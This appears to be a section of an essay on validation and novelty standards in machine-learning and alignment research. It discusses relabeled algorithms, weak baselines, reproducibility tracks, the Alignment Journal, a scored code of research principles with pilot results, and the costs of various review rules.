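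Aranha and colleagues observed that as optimisation journals became stricter, some researchers sent papers on metaphor-based algorithms to journals about the metaphor's subject. For example, an algorithm based on the mating of bats might go to a journal on bats. Editors usually noticed that these papers were out of place, but some got through because the reviewers did not know optimisation.

The continued growth does not show that the policies failed at the journals that adopted them. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues report the total for the whole literature, which could rise even if the stricter journals stopped publishing such papers. A better test would compare the number of these papers in each journal before and after its policy, but the letter's supporters have not reported that comparison.

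### Machine learning: checklists and critiques

Machine-learning conferences have mostly asked for fuller reporting rather than rejecting particular types of paper. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits NeurIPS with formal reporting standards that call for code, data and hyperparameters. Readers can use this information to discover that a baseline was run with outdated settings. But they have to check for this themselves, and a paper can meet every reporting requirement and still make an unfair comparison.

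Reviewers for Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) judge whether a paper's evidence supports its claims and whether the paper would interest some readers. They don't require a new method, so researchers have less to gain from claiming novelty and can submit a careful test of an old method under its old name. If they do claim novelty, reviewers can ask for evidence of it, as with any other claim.

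In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that better reviewing before publication will not be enough. Reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks, but finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose that conferences review and publish critiques of earlier papers, link each critique to its target and let the original researchers respond.

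Their examples include both kinds of fault. In 2023 the ICML conference gave an outstanding-paper award to D-Adaptation, a way of training without choosing a learning rate. Francesco Orabona replied that its core contribution was eight years old and that stronger guarantees already existed. Orabona also co-wrote the proposal for the new track, so this is one side's account of the dispute, though anyone can compare the proofs. Another researcher found that a new optimiser had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter, expecting that the field would not value a publication about it.

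One example comes from RLHF. A 2020 OpenAI paper on summarisation gave a formula for how far a model moves, in KL distance, when it produces *n* answers and keeps the best:

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The paper presented this formula as exact, but it is an upper bound. If a model always gives the same answer, choosing the best of four answers changes nothing, so the true distance is 0, but the formula gives 0.64. Several later studies used the formula to examine what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had rechecked those results.

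Under the proposed track, reviewers would judge whether critiques are correct, substantive, constructive and significant, and would reject those that "solely challenge attribution errors". This could exclude many reports of relabeling, even though the D-Adaptation dispute is about relabeling. Reviewers would have to distinguish a missing citation, as in the case of causal scrubbing, from a false claim that a procedure is new. The significance test also favours critiques of influential papers. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it would leave most obscure methods unexamined, as has happened with the 500 metaphor-based algorithms.

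Critiques can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe critics who claimed to have broken a defence for image classifiers, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. This is a good reason to review critiques properly instead of leaving them to social media.

### What conferences have adopted

NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal as a position paper in 2025 but has not created the track they wanted. The closest is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 and becomes an official NeurIPS track in December 2026. In its announcement, *MLRC 2026*, the conference acknowledges that the field's usual standard of novelty does little to reward reproducing other people's results. It values well-documented failures to reproduce a result as highly as confirmations.

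The NeurIPS reproducibility track is narrower than the proposal. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must first accept the paper, which appears in TMLR's proceedings rather than the conference's. The paper must also concern work published at a leading conference or journal since 2025. That date limit would exclude studies focused on the original DPO paper (2023) or on contrast-consistent search (2022), as well as many on early sparse autoencoders.

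In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and alphaXiv, two companies that host AI research online, ran a larger experiment in which they invited people to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%.

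These figures are not error rates for the conference. One verified claim is a low bar for a paper that makes several, and a claim may be unverified because the agent lacked the code or computing power to test it. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so some verdicts must be wrong or depend on how a team ran the test. The rules in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* also let agents replace a commercial model with a similar open one and still count the result as a full reproduction, if the original model was not part of the contribution. A different result might then be due to the replacement.

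Above all, the agents had to reproduce the claims as stated in the papers. If a paper compares a well-tuned method with a badly tuned baseline and releases its code, an agent that runs the code will find the same gap and verify the claim. A paper whose method is an exact copy of an older algorithm would also pass. Reproduction at this scale is impressive and can expose mistakes and missing materials, but it does not test whether the comparison was fair or the method was new.

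### A journal for alignment research

Alignment research now has its own journal. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on October 22 that the journal was open for submissions. Until then, much of the field's work had been reviewed mainly through forum comments. The journal's organisers think the weakness of this system is that a few popular posts get deep scrutiny and most get little.

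The Alignment Journal accepts work that is correct, insightful and valuable to at least some alignment researchers. It does not require strict novelty, and it welcomes syntheses and refutations of published results. Someone who restates an old method in a more useful way can therefore publish it as a restatement.

Each accepted paper also comes with a public summary by a reviewer. The journal plans for this "reviewer abstract" to cover the paper's weaknesses and its relationship to earlier work, so if a reviewer recognises an old method, readers will see this next to the paper. However, the plans allow authors who cannot agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors to withdraw the paper, and they could then publish it elsewhere without the criticism. The organisers tried reviewer abstracts at a 2025 conference and found very little conflict, which suggests that such withdrawals would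 be rare.

However, the journal's scope excludes much of the research where weak validation occurs. It normally declines benchmark papers without review, along with "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance". The second category would probably include many of the DPO variants. The journal might also decline some of the reruns that tested them, since a submission's main claim has to matter independently of any particular model, data set or benchmark. The journal can set a good example for theoretical work, but conferences will still have to review most new training methods.

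### Navaie's code and its pilot

Navaie proposes the most detailed set of rules specifically for safety research, a code of eight principles. A reviewer scores a paper on each principle as 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (meets the standard). Navaie tried the code on eight influential papers, four of them on RLHF and related methods. The last column combines Navaie's published group averages into a mean for all eight papers.

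| Principle | Main requirement for a score of 2 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough code, data and test material for outside scrutiny, or a documented reason for withholding it | 0.63 |
| Full reporting | Failures as well as successes, conflicts of interest, special access, and a way to correct errors | 0 |
| Claims in proportion to evidence | Clear measures, suitable baselines and at least one test of robustness | 1.00 |
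| Independent verification | A replication or attack by outsiders, or a release designed to support one | 0.63 |
| Care of research materials | Versioned files with permanent identifiers, a licence and a maintainer | 0.38 |
| Red-teaming | A systematic search for failures with a stated threat model | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty accounting | A structured list of assumptions and unknowns, and a statement of remaining risk | 0 |
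| Decision relevance | A statement of what the result does and does not imply, and when to rely on it | 1.00 |

The requirements increase with the stakes. Exploratory work mainly needs labeled conjectures, a list of uncertainties and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures needs outside verification and a red-team report. A claim used to justify releasing a model has to meet all eight principles, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information.

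To test whether different people would give similar scores, a second coder scored three of the papers, which gave 24 scores. The two coders agreed on 83% of these, with a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.79. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts a two-point disagreement more heavily than a one-point one. Because the sample is so small, 0.79 is a rough estimate. Navaie presents it as evidence that the scoring is workable, not as evidence that it is reliable in general or that high-scoring papers are better.

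The code still has some inconsistencies. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages are 0 for red-teaming, 0.75 for RLHF, and 1 for both interpretability and robustness. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that outsiders checked the work, because strong internal checks also earn 1 point. The code also comes close to a jingle error by giving two different requirements the same number. In the list of obligations, the eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene", which includes separating speculation from fact, but in the scoring guide it is "decision relevance".

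In a separate pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five simpler signs of good practice. Nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, one met the standard for openness, and one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

For zero cases out of *n*, the 95% interval that Navaie uses runs from 0 to

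1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²),

which is 27.8% when *n* is 10. A true rate of one in five is therefore well within the interval, and a random sample of ten would miss it entirely 11% of the time. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common. This is plausible, but the interval allows only for chance in which papers entered the sample. It does not allow for coding errors, and one person coded all ten. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is in progress.

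The choice of marker may matter more than the size of the sample. Independent teams usually test a method after its paper appears, so the paper cannot cite their results. For example, the paper that introduced contrast-consistent search would score zero, although Farquhar and colleagues tested the method thoroughly a year later. The pilot therefore suggests that outside checks before publication are uncommon. To find out how often alignment results are checked at all, researchers would have to look for later tests of each paper.

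None of Navaie's eight principles requires authors to look for earlier versions of their method, so a relabeled algorithm with open code, honest statistics and an outside replication could satisfy all eight.

### Which rule catches which fault

No single rule covers both relabeling and weak validation, so a venue would need a combination.

| Rule | Fault it is best at catching | What can still get through |
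|---|---|---|
| Component table | Relabeling | A precedent that neither authors nor reviewers know |
| Equal tuning budgets | A badly tuned baseline | A missing baseline |
| Required simple baseline | A missing baseline | A baseline in an unnecessarily weak form |
| Negative control | A measure that rewards the wrong thing | A weak method tested with a sound measure |
| Preregistration | Results selected after the experiment | A poor plan that the team follows faithfully |
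| Independent replication | Luck, mistakes and undisclosed choices | Relabeling, and any flaw that the second team copies |

In a component table, authors would list each working part of a method in ordinary terms, name its closest precedent and state how the two differ. For DPO, the only step marked as new would be the substitution that removes the reward model. The table helps even when authors do not know the literature, because reviewers and search tools can work from its plain descriptions. It would have been a good remedy for the separate vocabulary that Casper complained about. *Rigor in AI* argues that checking earlier work has to include neighbouring fields, since communities that cite mainly themselves can develop their own terms and sources.

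A rule on tuning should require authors to report how they tuned each method, even if exactly equal tuning is impossible. The useful details are the number of configurations tried for each method, the range searched for each setting, and whether the best value lay at the edge of that range. Readers can then judge whether the search was fair to each method.

The required baseline should depend on what the paper claims. A steering paper should compare its method with a written instruction to the model, a detection paper with a linear probe, and an unlearning paper with a simple filter. If possible, someone other than the authors should choose the baseline's form, to avoid a weak baseline like the one in Anthropic's probing study.

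Negative controls, such as a network with random weights or a safety monitor that always answers "unsafe", are often the easiest of these checks to run. If a control scores well, the measure needs to change before anyone can interpret the new method's score.

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the main measure and the planned analysis before running the experiment. It prevents a team from trying many benchmarks and reporting the one that worked. If a useless method has a 5% chance of a false success on each of five independent benchmarks, it has a 23% chance of at least one false success. The plan should also specify the baselines and their tuning budgets, since otherwise a team can preregister an unfair comparison.

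The replication rule takes the most resources to follow and is the hardest to replace, because replication can expose mistakes the original team missed. It works best when the second team is allowed to retune the baselines and add new ones. A team that only reruns the original code with the original settings tests little more than whether the program runs.

### What the rules would cost

Reviewers' time is the scarcest resource. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of NeurIPS submissions in 2025 at over 27,000. A rule that added one day of reviewer work per paper would require more than 100 working years for that conference alone. Component tables and tuning reports are therefore more practical than asking reviewers to do the comparison themselves, because authors do most of the work.

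Venues can also check only some claims, and Navaie suggests using a lottery to choose which ones get outside verification. If a conference checked one paper in ten at random, a team with five papers would have a 41% chance of at least one check, which might be enough to discourage careless reporting. Paying reviewers is another option. The Alignment Journal expects to spend about $3,000 per paper on review and estimates that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so review would add between 1.5% and 6%. At $3,000 each, reviewing all 27,000 NeurIPS submissions would cost about $81 million.

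Strict rules can also give established researchers too much control. Whether a concept is "useful and novel" is partly a matter of opinion, and the people best qualified to judge have often built competing methods. Dorigo, for example, invented ant colony optimisation and wrote Swarm Intelligence's submission policy. Rules about plain terminology and fair comparison leave less room for favouritism because outsiders can check how editors apply them.

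Many university groups could not afford a rerun as large as the one by Gorbatovski and colleagues, so without help, a rule meant to expose weak evidence could mainly keep out small teams. Navaie recommends public computing credits, shared test tools and grants for replication. A venue could also accept tests on smaller models if the paper limits its claims accordingly.

A ban on repeated techniques would do harm if it covered useful reframings. Sullivan and Koller found a flaw in GRPO by describing it as a different kind of method, and a strict novelty rule might have discouraged them from trying. This is a reason to require accurate labels rather than reject every paper whose parts are old. A component table lets a team state that its algorithm is familiar and its analysis is new. Reviewers can then ask whether the analysis led to a better method, a new prediction or a simpler proof.

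Secrecy is the hardest problem, because companies can publish on their own websites, where conference rules do not apply, or not publish at all. They may have good reasons to withhold model weights or instructions for an attack. Navaie proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels: full publication, publication with sensitive parts removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee with at least one independent reviewer would approve each restriction, and a public log would record what the company withheld and when the decision comes up for review.

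This could work for many of the checks described here. Without releasing the model, a company can report how many settings it tried for each method, which baselines it ran and how they scored. Outsiders would still have to trust those numbers unless some of them had access to the model. A company that accepts this scrutiny when others don't takes on burdens its competitors avoid, much as a single strict journal loses papers to the others. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to impose the requirements on everyone, and suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.
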